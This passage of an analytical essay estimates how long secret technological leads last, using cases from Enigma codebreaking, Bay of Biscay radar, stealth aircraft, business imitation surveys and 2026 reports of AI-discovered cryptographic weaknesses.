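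The codebreakers could never read all the German traffic. In March 1944 Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and found the keys for just over half. Ratcliff reports that the share was 62 per cent for the air force and 30 per cent for the army. Germany's wartime codemakers did not accept that Enigma had failed until 1974, when the British government acknowledged it.

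### Leads that lasted decades

Peacetime agencies have kept some leads for much longer, usually by keeping mathematical discoveries secret. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. In *public-key cryptography*, the recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encipher a message, and keeps secret a second key that deciphers it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, based on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public.

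Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with the kind of key exchange Williamson had devised at GCHQ. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years on the idea and three or four on the method that mattered most. The agency did not reveal that it had got there first until 1997, but its lead had ended two decades earlier, without any leak. It's also hard to identify what GCHQ gained from the lead, since the computers of the time were too slow to make the method attractive and the agency did not use it before outsiders caught up.

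In *differential cryptanalysis*, the codebreaker enciphers many pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way and counts how often the results differ in another fixed way. A good cipher would make all the resulting differences about equally common, so a bias can reveal part of the key. Researchers at IBM discovered the technique by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American government's standard cipher in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that the NSA already knew the technique and that IBM had agreed to keep it secret.

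Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990, about 16 years after the designers of DES had found it. It worked well against several ciphers by other designers, but barely against DES. Breaking DES this way required the encryptions of 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, which is hardly practical, while trying keys one by one takes 2⁵⁵ attempts on average. The designers had built in protection against an attack that no outsider knew about. They seem not to have foreseen *linear cryptanalysis*, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 and which does slightly better against DES, so their lead was probably in one technique and not in the whole subject.

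The longest of these leads depended on owning the supplier. In 2020 the Washington Post and two European broadcasters reported, from the CIA's internal history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970 and rigged many of its cipher machines so that they could read customers' messages. The firm sold machines to more than 120 countries. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers had several warnings. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and the Baltimore Sun published much of the story in 1995. Some governments stopped buying, but Iran was soon a customer again. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so this method never reached the most valuable targets.

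These cases differ from the wartime ones partly in who had to respond. A rival can't change its system in response to a technique it has never heard of, and rediscovering the technique may take an entire profession. Crypto AG's customers could have paid to switch suppliers, but only if they distrusted a neutral Swiss company enough to do so.

### The Soviet changes of 1948

After 1945 American and British codebreakers turned to the Soviet Union, and within a year or two they were reading several of its military cipher systems. During 1948 the Soviets stopped using these systems one after another. The last big change came on Friday 29 October, which American codebreakers remembered as Black Friday. The Americans had lost their best source of information on Soviet forces, and they still had not replaced it when the Korean War started in June 1950.

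The most likely cause was William Weisband, a Russian linguist at the US Army's codebreaking agency who had worked for Soviet intelligence. American investigators identified him in 1950, and a court jailed him for contempt after he failed to appear before a grand jury, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. If he was the source, the Soviet Union learned which ciphers to replace from someone who had seen the codebreaking work. It could then skip the slowest part of the response, which is noticing losses, weighing explanations and deciding whether to trust its own statisticians. Such a warning helps only if the recipient believes it, and the German navy did not believe a similar report it had in August 1943.

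### The warnings of December 2026

AI models have found a new cryptanalytic lead. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's reason, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He stressed that there was no immediate threat.

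On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the findings had stayed secret since the summer, and that Google had also reported fast progress to the government, though to a lesser extent. The two companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

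IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years before outsiders rediscovered it. In this case, at least two companies reached similar results within the same few months. This suggests a much shorter lead in mathematics that AI can find, at least over rivals with comparable models. It is weaker evidence about rivals with worse models, and without the dates, outsiders can't tell which company was first or by how much.

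The move to post-quantum encryption will be slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain still requires its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The Allies replaced Naval Cipher No. 3 in four weeks, but they had only one cipher to replace and a list of the ships that carried it. The NSA now also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

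A new cipher protects only messages sent after it is adopted. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later. American codebreakers did the same with Soviet intelligence telegrams from the 1940s and were still working on them in 1980. For secrets like these, breaking a cipher can remain valuable for decades after the cipher falls out of use.

### What the archives leave out

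Public archives, like the record of trading firms, leave out both very long and very short advantages. They hold no file on a break that still works, and a team that reads a cipher for two weeks, until its users change it on schedule, leaves few documents for historians.

The records of the side whose codes were broken are also a poor guide. German files on Enigma record repeated inquiries that cleared the cipher. If the British files had stayed closed, the German ones would suggest that Enigma was never in danger. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* dates from November 1945, six months after Germany surrendered.

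Even old, harmless secrets can come out slowly. Typex was the British counterpart of Enigma, and the US Navy's history records no German success against it. An American report on German attempts to break Typex stayed classified until 2018, and *German Cryptanalytic Attacks on the British World War II "TYPEX" Machine* (2018) opens with the question of why declassification took so long.

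## Radar in the Bay of Biscay: what the wartime records show

Radar works by transmitting, so anyone with a suitable receiver can detect it, whereas codebreakers can work for years without giving off anything a rival might notice. The contest over the Bay of Biscay therefore moved faster than most contests over ciphers, and both sides kept monthly records of it.

Most of the U-boats hunting Allied ships in the Atlantic sailed from French ports and had to cross the bay on the way out and back. Under water they ran on batteries, and they had to surface during the crossing, usually at night, to recharge them with their diesel engines. British aircraft patrolled the bay to catch them.

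### Why the U-boat can detect the aircraft first

A radar set sends out a pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. The pulse spreads as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. The target reflects a little of it, and the echo spreads again on the way back, which brings in the square of the distance a second time:

signal at the target = a × P / R²

echo at the radar = b × P / R⁴

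P is the transmitter's power, R is the distance, and a and b depend on the equipment and the target. When the distance doubles, the signal at the target falls to a quarter, but the echo at the radar falls to a sixteenth.

Increasing the radar's power does not solve the problem. Four times the power lets the aircraft detect a U-boat from 1.4 times as far away, but lets the U-boat detect the aircraft from twice as far.

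A U-boat's radar-warning receiver takes in much more noise than a radar does, because its operator doesn't know the wavelength of the signal or the direction it will come from. A radar operator knows both and can shut out everything else. McCue judges that the receiver still usually has the advantage, and estimates practical ranges of 15 miles for the German receivers and 5 for the British radars. OP-20-G put the maximum range of Metox, the first German receiver, at only about 6 miles, which would be barely more than McCue's figure for the radars.

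False alarms also made radar warnings less useful to U-boats. An aircraft lost a few minutes if its radar operator mistook a wave for a U-boat, but a captain who dived at every faint signal couldn't recharge the batteries and took much longer to cross the bay, so captains had reason to ignore some warnings.

### From metre-wave radar to the snorkel

In early 1942, British metre-wave radar lost contact with U-boats during the last mile of an aircraft's approach. Humphrey Leigh, a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer working outside official channels, had built a searchlight for that last mile. A senior commander opposed it for two months before admitting that this was a mistake.

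Aircraft with the Leigh Light began night patrols in June 1942. They made only about 20 sightings in June and July, according to Lovell, but the attacks frightened U-boat crews into surfacing by day instead. Daytime patrols then made nearly 40 sightings in September. Much of the gain therefore came from the crews' reaction.

Metox went to sea that same month. The Germans could respond in about three months because they had a French receiver to adapt and had recovered a British radar set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia. Recognizing the radar, understanding it and building a receiver each took little time, and deployment took the longest.

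The British changed wavelength to 10 centimetres by converting H2S, a radar that bombers used to map the ground. Two aircraft flew the first patrol with it on 1 March 1943. On 17 March one of them found a U-boat nine miles away, but the aircraft's searchlight jammed. The next night the same aircraft attacked a U-boat whose crew showed no sign of expecting it. U-boats began surfacing by day again, and in May aircraft made nearly 100 daylight sightings.

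By then the Germans had owned a 10-centimetre set for three months, having found it in a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. McCue gives the date as March 1943, as does *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* (1946), a US Navy analysis by Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike, but the correct date is early February. Using the minutes of the German committee set up to study the set, *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) shows that the committee was formed within two weeks of the find and first met on 22 February. U-boat command recognised the threat in September, about seven months after the crash and six after the first patrol.

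According to McCue, the first U-boat sets of Naxos, the new German receiver, were too insensitive to pick up the British radar at all, so the Germans concluded that no such radar was in use. This is a better explanation than that of Philip Morse and George Kimball, who analysed the campaign for the US Navy and blamed a "criminal lack of liaison" between the German air force and navy. Poor liaison is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the minutes show that the navy already had five Naxos sets by 19 May and that the committee discussed a U-boat version on 22 June.

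Naxos took longer to build than Metox had. It needed a new kind of detector, and in June 1943 the electronics firm Telefunken was making 50 a week. Bauer attributes the slow German response to bombing and a shortage of engineers, not to a failure to understand the technology. A marginally useful Naxos reached the U-boats in October. The better aerial arrived in February 1944, but Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April, probably because fitting them took time.

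| Advantage | Recognition and understanding | Building and deployment | Time to an effective answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British metre-wave radar with Leigh Light, June 1942 | Weeks, helped by a captured set | First sets in September 1942, most boats by December | 3 to 6 months |
| British 10-centimetre radar, March 1943 | 6 months, despite a captured set | Weak sets in October 1943, effective ones in April 1944 | 13 months |
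| British 3-centimetre radar, captured January 1944 | Short | Aerial in use by May 1944 | Ready before the radar had found many U-boats |
| German snorkel, early 1944 | Known to the British by August 1944 | No good answer | None by the end of the war |

Captured equipment shortened the German response to every British radar except the 10-centimetre one.

The German commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, changed tactics without waiting for a receiver. In April 1943 he ordered U-boats to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns. In June they began crossing in groups of three to five, because one aircraft carried only enough depth charges for one boat. The British responded by flying in loose formation, and Dönitz then ordered crews to stay under water as long as possible. Nothing had to be built for these changes, and they needed almost no deployment because he could radio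 the orders to boats already at sea.

In the spring of 1943, months before the Germans had a working receiver, Lovell's laboratory started work on the next British radar, which had four times the power and a control that let the operator turn the power down during the approach. By the two formulas, if an aircraft halves its distance to the U-boat and cuts its power to a quarter, the signal at the U-boat stays constant, but the echo at the aircraft becomes four times as strong. The U-boat's crew therefore can't tell from the signal that the aircraft is getting closer.

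The British received the first of these aircraft only at the end of January 1944, after U-boats had begun to use Naxos with some success. The 3-centimetre set was ready sooner, but the Air Staff kept all the available equipment for bombing. Lovell thought the delay did little harm because the U-boat crews had not recovered their confidence.

The last German countermeasure was the snorkel, a tube that drew in air so a U-boat could run its diesel engines just below the surface. A Dutch inventor had developed it before the war, but the German navy had not adopted it. Sternhell and Thorndike calculated how well radar found snorkels near Britain between November 1944 and March 1945. In 19,360 flying hours, aircraft made 16 night sightings or brief radar contacts. That corresponds to searching a strip a tenth of a mile wide, about 1 per cent of the width that could be searched for a surfaced U-boat.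 But U-boats using snorkels moved slowly and had to hunt in narrower waters, where ships could look for them.

### Measuring the contest by the month

The number of U-boats that aircraft sighted depends on how much they flew and how many U-boats were there to see. Wartime analysts therefore used the *operational sweep rate*:

sweep rate = sightings / (flying hours × U-boats per square mile)

In May 1943 aircraft made 98 sightings in 5,350 hours, while an average of 11.35 U-boats were in the bay's 130,000 searchable square miles. The sweep rate was therefore 210 square miles per hour, as if each aircraft had searched that area every hour without missing anything.

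The rates below are calculated from McCue's monthly figures, which take the number of U-boats from Dönitz's war diary.

| Period | Sightings | Flying hours | Sweep rate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–May 1942 | 33 | 2,700 | 335 | – |
| June–September 1942 | 122 | 13,650 | 228 | Leigh Light |
| October 1942–February 1943 | 93 | 19,630 | 69 | Metox |
| March–July 1943 | 333 | 28,750 | 150 | 10-centimetre radar |
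| August 1943–January 1944 | 84 | 39,000 | 32 | Long submergence, then Naxos |

The figures do not show that the Leigh Light raised the sweep rate. The rate was higher before June 1942, but that estimate rests on only 33 sightings. Sixteen of them were in May, when McCue suspects crews were already using the light. The later changes are much clearer. The rate fell by 70 per cent after Metox arrived, more than doubled with the new radar, and fell by almost 80 per cent after July 1943. That last fall began before the Germans knew what the new radar was.

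Daylight could have caused much of this, because the British introduced their radars in spring and the German responses mostly came later in the year. McCue removed the seasons in two ways. One was Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of figures into regular waves, so that the 12-month wave can be taken out. The other was an equation that predicts the sweep rate from the hours of daylight:

sweep rate = 16 × hours of daylight − 42

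Daylight explained only 14 per cent of the variation. Whether adjusted for daylight or by the Fourier method, the rate still tended to rise when the British introduced something new and fall when the Germans did. The Fourier method probably removes too much, because new equipment caused part of the yearly cycle.

McCue then tested how long good or bad spells lasted. A month's adjusted sweep rate was fairly similar to the rates of the next four months and unrelated to later ones. The correlations narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. McCue takes them, with reservations, as a sign that an innovation shifted the balance about every five months.

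McCue also estimated the average response to a single innovation. The sweep rate immediately moved in the innovator's favor, but after six to eight weeks it had swung past its starting point, to the innovator's disadvantage. It then moved back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. The backlash might come from the enemy's countermeasure, overconfidence, or the novelty wearing off. Dönitz had to issue the order for long submergence twice, although the first order was still in force.

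The later swings in that curve are not very reliable, because McCue estimated two years of response from only two years of data and a handful of innovations. The 10-centimetre radar kept the sweep rate high for five months, much longer than McCue's average of six to eight weeks, which mixes that radar with much weaker innovations. Long submergence was the most effective German measure, and its effect faded much less than that of the others.

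### Tankers, decryption and merchant ships

The purpose of sighting U-boats was to protect merchant ships. McCue built a model that follows U-boats as they move between ports, the bay, the open Atlantic and the repair yards. For January 1942 to January 1944, it gives 1,707 merchant ships sunk, compared with an actual total of 1,650. The table shows the model's result when one decision changes.

| German decision | Merchant ships sunk in the model |
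|---|---|
| As it happened | 1,707 |
| Effective Naxos in April 1943 instead of October | 1,714 |
| Longest possible submergence throughout | 1,568 |
| Crossing the bay on the surface throughout | 1,822 |

McCue's model thus suggests that the Germans would have sunk about seven more merchant ships if they had not taken months to connect the captured radar with their losses. Sternhell and Thorndike called the same delay a significant factor in the U-boat war. McCue's figure is smaller than the model's error of 57 ships, so it means only that the effect was probably small. One reason is that the French repair yards were overloaded, so many of the extra U-boats that survived the crossing would have had to wait for repairs.

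Staying submerged protected U-boats in the bay better than any radar warning receiver, but it slowed the crossing and left them less time to sink ships. Judged by ships sunk, the measure that mattered to Dönitz, crossing on the surface would have been the better policy despite the risk.

McCue concludes that tanker submarines, rather than any electronic device, were the most effective German aid to crossing the bay. They refuelled other U-boats in mid-ocean, which gave about ten boats an extra month at sea each and saved them 20 crossings in total. The most potent Allied tool was the decryption of U-boat messages, because it revealed where the tankers would be. In June 1943 the US Navy ship *Bogue* used this information to sink a tanker just before a planned refuelling. The Americans then attacked refuelling points openly.

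By late summer the Germans had lost their tankers, and Dönitz withdrew most of his U-boats from the North Atlantic. The official British history describes the contribution of decryption as hard to assess, but McCue's ranking fits the model well, since a boat that refuels at sea avoids the radar patrols.

### What a belief in a countermeasure cost

In August 1941, well before U-boats carried radar receivers, some Allied crews suspected that U-boats were detecting their radar. British aircraft tested this by switching their radar off in alternate weeks. They made three contacts in 528 hours with radar off and eight in 541 hours with it on. These numbers are small, but they did not support the suspicion.

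Metox may have worked partly by reassuring crews. Near Trinidad, where U-boats also carried receivers, aircraft using radar between August 1942 and January 1943 searched 241 square miles an hour, against 127 for aircraft not using it, which suggests the receivers did not work well. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that in the Bay of Biscay, Metox gave captains the confidence to surface at night again, which was safer than surfacing by day whether or not the receiver detected much.

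In late 1943, Allied aircrews heard reports of Naxos, a German radar warning receiver, and a growing number of their radar contacts vanished before anyone saw a U-boat. Several squadrons stopped using radar altogether. Sternhell and Thorndike checked the results of night flying over the bay from October 1943 to January 1944. Based on earlier months, they expected 149 contacts. Crews sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 contacts, probably U-boats, disappeared before crews could see them. The remaining 38 expected contacts were never made.

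Naxos prevented at most 69 per cent of the expected sightings. That figure attributes the whole shortfall to Naxos, but U-boats were also staying under water more. Sternhell and Thorndike put the loss at perhaps 25 to 50 per cent, averaged over day and night and over other areas. Radar under most conditions still searched several times as much sea as a lookout could. A squadron that left its radar on at night lost at most about two thirds of its sightings, while one that switched it off for fear of Naxos lost nearly all of them, because crews could rarely see a U-boat in the dark without a full moon.

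A similar mistake hurt the Germans. They feared that aircraft could home in on radiation from the Metox receiver, and a British prisoner encouraged that fear with a false story about the range at which this was possible. In August 1943 they banned the receiver. Captains then distrusted its replacement, even though the new receiver radiated far less. They also rarely switched on the aircraft-warning radar that some boats carried, because they feared Allied listening equipment long before the Allies had enough of it to matter.

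### Window, which both sides held back

Militaries can also keep a device secret because they fear the enemy will copy it. *Window*, which the Germans called Düppel, consisted of strips of metallised paper that aircraft dropped to fill radar screens with false echoes. The RAF held it back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. The Germans had tested their own version and feared that the British would learn of it and use it against them.

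HistoryNet reports that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped all research on the strips and forbade work on a counter to them. The ban on countermeasures does not fit a German timetable from about December 1943, reproduced in the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations*. According to the timetable, the air ministry called for immediate countermeasures in October 1942, and a test station reported on the problem in January 1943. The timetable is the better evidence, though whoever compiled it afterwards had a motive to show that officials had been diligent.

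The RAF first dropped Window, strips that reflect radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 aircraft. On 10 August German engineers demonstrated a device that used speed to distinguish aircraft from the slower, wind-blown strips. On 11 September they showed an improved version and another device that recognised the effect of propellers on the echo. These were demonstrations of equipment not yet in general use, so the full response took longer. The first demonstration came within 17 days because the Germans had understood the threat long before. Even so, their radar crews had no working answer on the night of the raid, so the British gained from using Window first.

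### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is another contest between radio equipment and countermeasures, and observers describe a much faster pace. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that each side was developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a policy institute. The war correspondent David Kirichenko gave a typical figure of a few months, sometimes a few weeks. The Australian Army Research Centre, drawing on interviews from 2024 to 2026, describes the cycle as accelerating.

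The Germans took about three months to respond to metre-wave radar, which would be at the slow end of Bendett's range. They took 13 months to get an effective receiver for 10-centimetre radar, which would be far outside that range.

One reason for the difference is that changing frequency has become easier. The British took almost three years to go from inventing the transmitter valve for 10-centimetre radar to flying patrols with that radar over the bay. GIS's *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian drone links, built from cheap civilian parts, that alert the operator to jamming and switch channels automatically. Russian jamming has not stopped Ukraine's small drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has begun fitting jammers to some of its long-range Shahed drones to protect them from Ukrainian interceptor drones.

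A supplier can also end an advantage suddenly. On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that the block was already making it harder for Russian forces to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. The institute expected the loss to be only partial, because Russian forces had been building up other methods since late 2025, including networks in which drones relay each other's signals.

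The Ukrainian figures are observers' estimates of the time between successive changes, many of them small. They are not directly comparable with the dates of the receivers, because 13 months is the time it took to find an effective answer to one large change. Dönitz's orders to the U-boats are a closer match. Between April and August 1943 he changed their method of crossing the bay three times, or about once every two months, which is within Bendett's range.

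## The cases on one scale, checked against larger samples

The evidence so far is measured in different units, from basis points to sweep rates, and from different starting points. The table puts fourteen of the advantages on one scale, in months. Each count starts when the holder first used the advantage or, for stock predictors and baseball, when a publication described it. The count ends when rivals matched or countered the advantage, or when the advantage had lost half its value. A plus sign marks an advantage that had not ended when its record stopped.

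| Advantage and start | When rivals learned of it | Months | What stopped the count | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British metre-wave radar with searchlight, June 1942 | Within weeks | 3 | Countermeasure | Good |
| British reading of U-boat Enigma, June 1941 | 1974 | 8 | Cipher change | Good |
| Trading on ChatGPT's reading of headlines, late 2021 | April 2023 | 12 | Half the value gone | Weak, noisy sample |
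| British 10-centimetre radar, March 1943 | September 1943 | 13 | Countermeasure | Good |
| German snorkel, early 1944 | By August 1944 | 15+ | End of the war | Fair, rough start date |
| German reading of Naval Cipher No. 3, early 1942 | May 1943 | 16 | Cipher change | Fair, rough start date |
| Published stock predictors | Publication, or a year before | 30 | Half the value gone | Good, average of 97 |
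| British reading of the German naval code, October 1914 | From 1923 | 31 | Cipher change | Good |
| Baseball's cheap walks, June 2003 | June 2003 or earlier | 36 | Half the value gone | Disputed |
| Polish reading of army Enigma, December 1932 | Late 1939, in part | 72 | Cipher change | Good |
| GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography, 1970 | 1997 | 72 | Rediscovery | Good |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | 1994 | 192 | Rediscovery | Fair, a designer's account |
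| Medallion fund, 1988 | Methods still secret | 372+ | End of the record | Fair, one survivor |
| Rigged Crypto AG machines, 1970 | Suspected from 1992 | 576 | Owner withdrew | Fair, press reports |

These months measure different things. A trader could still earn nearly half the original return from a stock predictor after 30 months, whereas Bletchley Park lost the ability to read U-boat traffic overnight. The codebreaking figures mostly reflect how often the other side changed its ciphers, and returns from trading on headlines began to fall before ChatGPT was available.

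Other cases don't fit the scale. A firm that wins a trading race by a few millionths of a second has to win the next one separately. The figures for drones in Ukraine measure the time between small changes. The companies that found new weaknesses in encryption in 2026 are withholding the dates.

### A survival estimate

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of leads that last beyond a given time. Each time a lead ends, the method calculates the fraction of leads still under observation that continue, and the estimate is the product of all such fractions up to the given time. If a lead's record stops before the lead ends, as the snorkel's does, the lead is called *censored*. It counts as surviving until its record stops, then drops out of the calculation.

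If d leads end at a certain time and n were still under observation just before it, the estimate is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every ending up to time t

The first ten rows give these results:

| Months | Leads under observation | Share surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 31 | 3 | 0.24 |
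| 36 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 72 | 1 | 0 |

The number of leads under observation drops from seven to five between 13 and 16 months because one lead ended and the snorkel's record stopped. The median is 16 months, when the share of leads surviving first falls below half.

That median depends heavily on which cases are included, because no lead in the list ended between 16 and 30 months. Adding a single longer case, such as Spread Networks' cable, which faster links overtook within three years, would raise it to 30 months. Adding the last four rows of the table, all peacetime secrets, raises the median to 31 months and the share of leads that survive five years from 12 to 40 per cent. Secret cases therefore change the long end of the estimate far more than the middle. Adding three forgotten leads that each lasted a month would lower the ten-case median to 13 months.

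These figures can't be used as the probability that a new lead will last. Historians and journalists picked these leads after the outcomes were known, often because the ending made a good story, and no calculation on the resulting list can correct for that. Doctors can use Kaplan-Meier to estimate a patient's chances because a trial enrols its patients before anyone knows how they will fare.

### How soon companies learn of rivals' products, and what copying costs

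Surveys of companies come closer to a fair sample. In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how fast technical information leaks. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

After learning about a product, rivals still need time to copy it. Mansfield and colleagues had also studied 48 new products, chosen more or less at random, from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* (Mansfield, 1986) reports that imitating a product cost on average 65 per cent as much as the original and took 70 per cent as long. The cost covers everything from research to factories and the start of marketing. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the figures for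 the other 14 are the innovating firms' estimates.

Together, the two surveys show how much a company's lead depends on when its rival starts. Suppose a company launches a product three years after deciding to develop it. A rival that hears of the decision after 15 months, starts at once and needs 70 per cent as long, or about 25 months, reaches the market about four months behind. If the rival instead starts a year after the launch and takes the same 25 months, it is about three years behind.

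The products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40 per cent of the time the original took or longer than the original. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often the reason was that the innovator had know-how that patents do not disclose, gained from years of making related products.

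Patents protected these companies less than people usually assume. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by a few months at most. Drugs were the main exception, because an imitator can often work out cheaply what a medicine contains. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying easier by disclosing what the firm had kept secret.

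Four years after launch, 40 per cent of the patented successes still had no imitator, against 12 per cent in the ten-case estimate. The comparison is loose, since a product can go without imitators because few rivals want its market, whereas navies at war had every reason to respond. An imitator's arrival also doesn't halve the innovator's profits. Still, the better sample suggests that the famous cases make leads look too short.

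Citation studies give longer delays than Mansfield's surveys. According to *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common lag before one American firm cites another's scientific paper is 3.3 years, and the equivalent lag for technology is 4.8 years. Citations probably appear some time after the knowledge has spread, because the citing firm must first do its own work and publish it.

A new method takes even longer to spread through a whole industry. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique. A leader can therefore stop being the only user of a method long before it loses its edge over the average competitor.

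### Competitors now arrive sooner

Most of Mansfield's data come from the few decades after the Second World War. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major product innovations over a century. The average time from a product's commercial launch to the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

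If that decline was steady, the interval halved about every 23 years. Extending the trend to 2026 would give an interval of about nine months, but the data end in 1986 and the trend may not have continued. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which removed the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also shortened the interval, so some early products may have gone decades without competitors because their markets were small.

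A review chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), also concludes that competitors now seem to respond faster than they used to. It warns that studies define "first mover" inconsistently. A company can be first with a technology, with a product or in a particular market, so it may have three different leads.

### Races between states

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important, and used them to judge how far ahead a leading AI project might be.

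| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
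| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

The fusion bomb has two dates because the Soviet Union tested a weaker design in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Bostrom's gap of 36 months matches the later test, and using the earlier one would shorten it to nine months.

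Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The median of the six gaps is 20 months, close to the 16 months from the ten-case estimate. But both superpowers had entered these races and badly wanted to win them, so the sample is weak evidence about leads that nobody contests. The gaps to the third country are much longer, from five years for the fusion bomb to 42 for human spaceflight.

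Much older leads lasted longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, partly by making it a capital crime to reveal the technique. Bostrom thinks leads have shortened as knowledge has spread faster, but that there is a limit to how short they can get, because a project that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch to the better one, even if it can watch its rival closely.

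*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) examines how long a military lead lasts. It is a US Air Force intelligence officer's thesis at the Air University, not an official finding. It compares early-warning radar in Britain and Germany, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. Britain's radar advantage was short, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and the stealth advantage lasted about twenty. The bomb monopoly was shorter than American leaders had expected because the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets at least two years' notice of the plutonium design.

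Brow argues that the most important factors are how well a country builds a technology into its strategy and an unstable political situation. Germany had the better science in the 1930s, but Britain connected its radar stations to fighter squadrons through a single command system. Three cases are too few to rank the causes, but the radar example shows that a country can lead in research without leading in use.

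### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar energy that air defences detect them only at short range. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, cutting the detection range to a tenth requires cutting the aircraft's apparent size on radar to a ten-thousandth. The American programme adopted that goal in 1974. Its first combat aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and Iraq shot none down in the 1991 Gulf War.

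Secrecy explains less of this lead than one might expect. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Westwick (2021) reports that the Soviets knew of the programme from American trade magazines by 1975, within a year of the first studies. A vital part of the theory came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who had published a better way to calculate how objects scatter radar waves. American designers read his work in a US Air Force translation.

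Building the aircraft was the hard part. Westwick gives several reasons:

- The United States had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, so by the early 1970s it had engineers who knew the subject, test ranges that could measure very faint echoes and computer programs for the calculations.
- Workers had to shape panels to extremely fine tolerances and handle radar-absorbing materials that changed with temperature, pressure and humidity.
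- Designers and production staff worked in the same building, so the people making a part could tell the designers when it was impossible to make.

Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced design group, thought the Soviets could not have copied the SR-71, an earlier Lockheed aircraft, even with its blueprints, because they couldn't work titanium well enough. The Soviet Union seems to have had similar trouble building quiet submarines, which need strict quality control in the shipyard.

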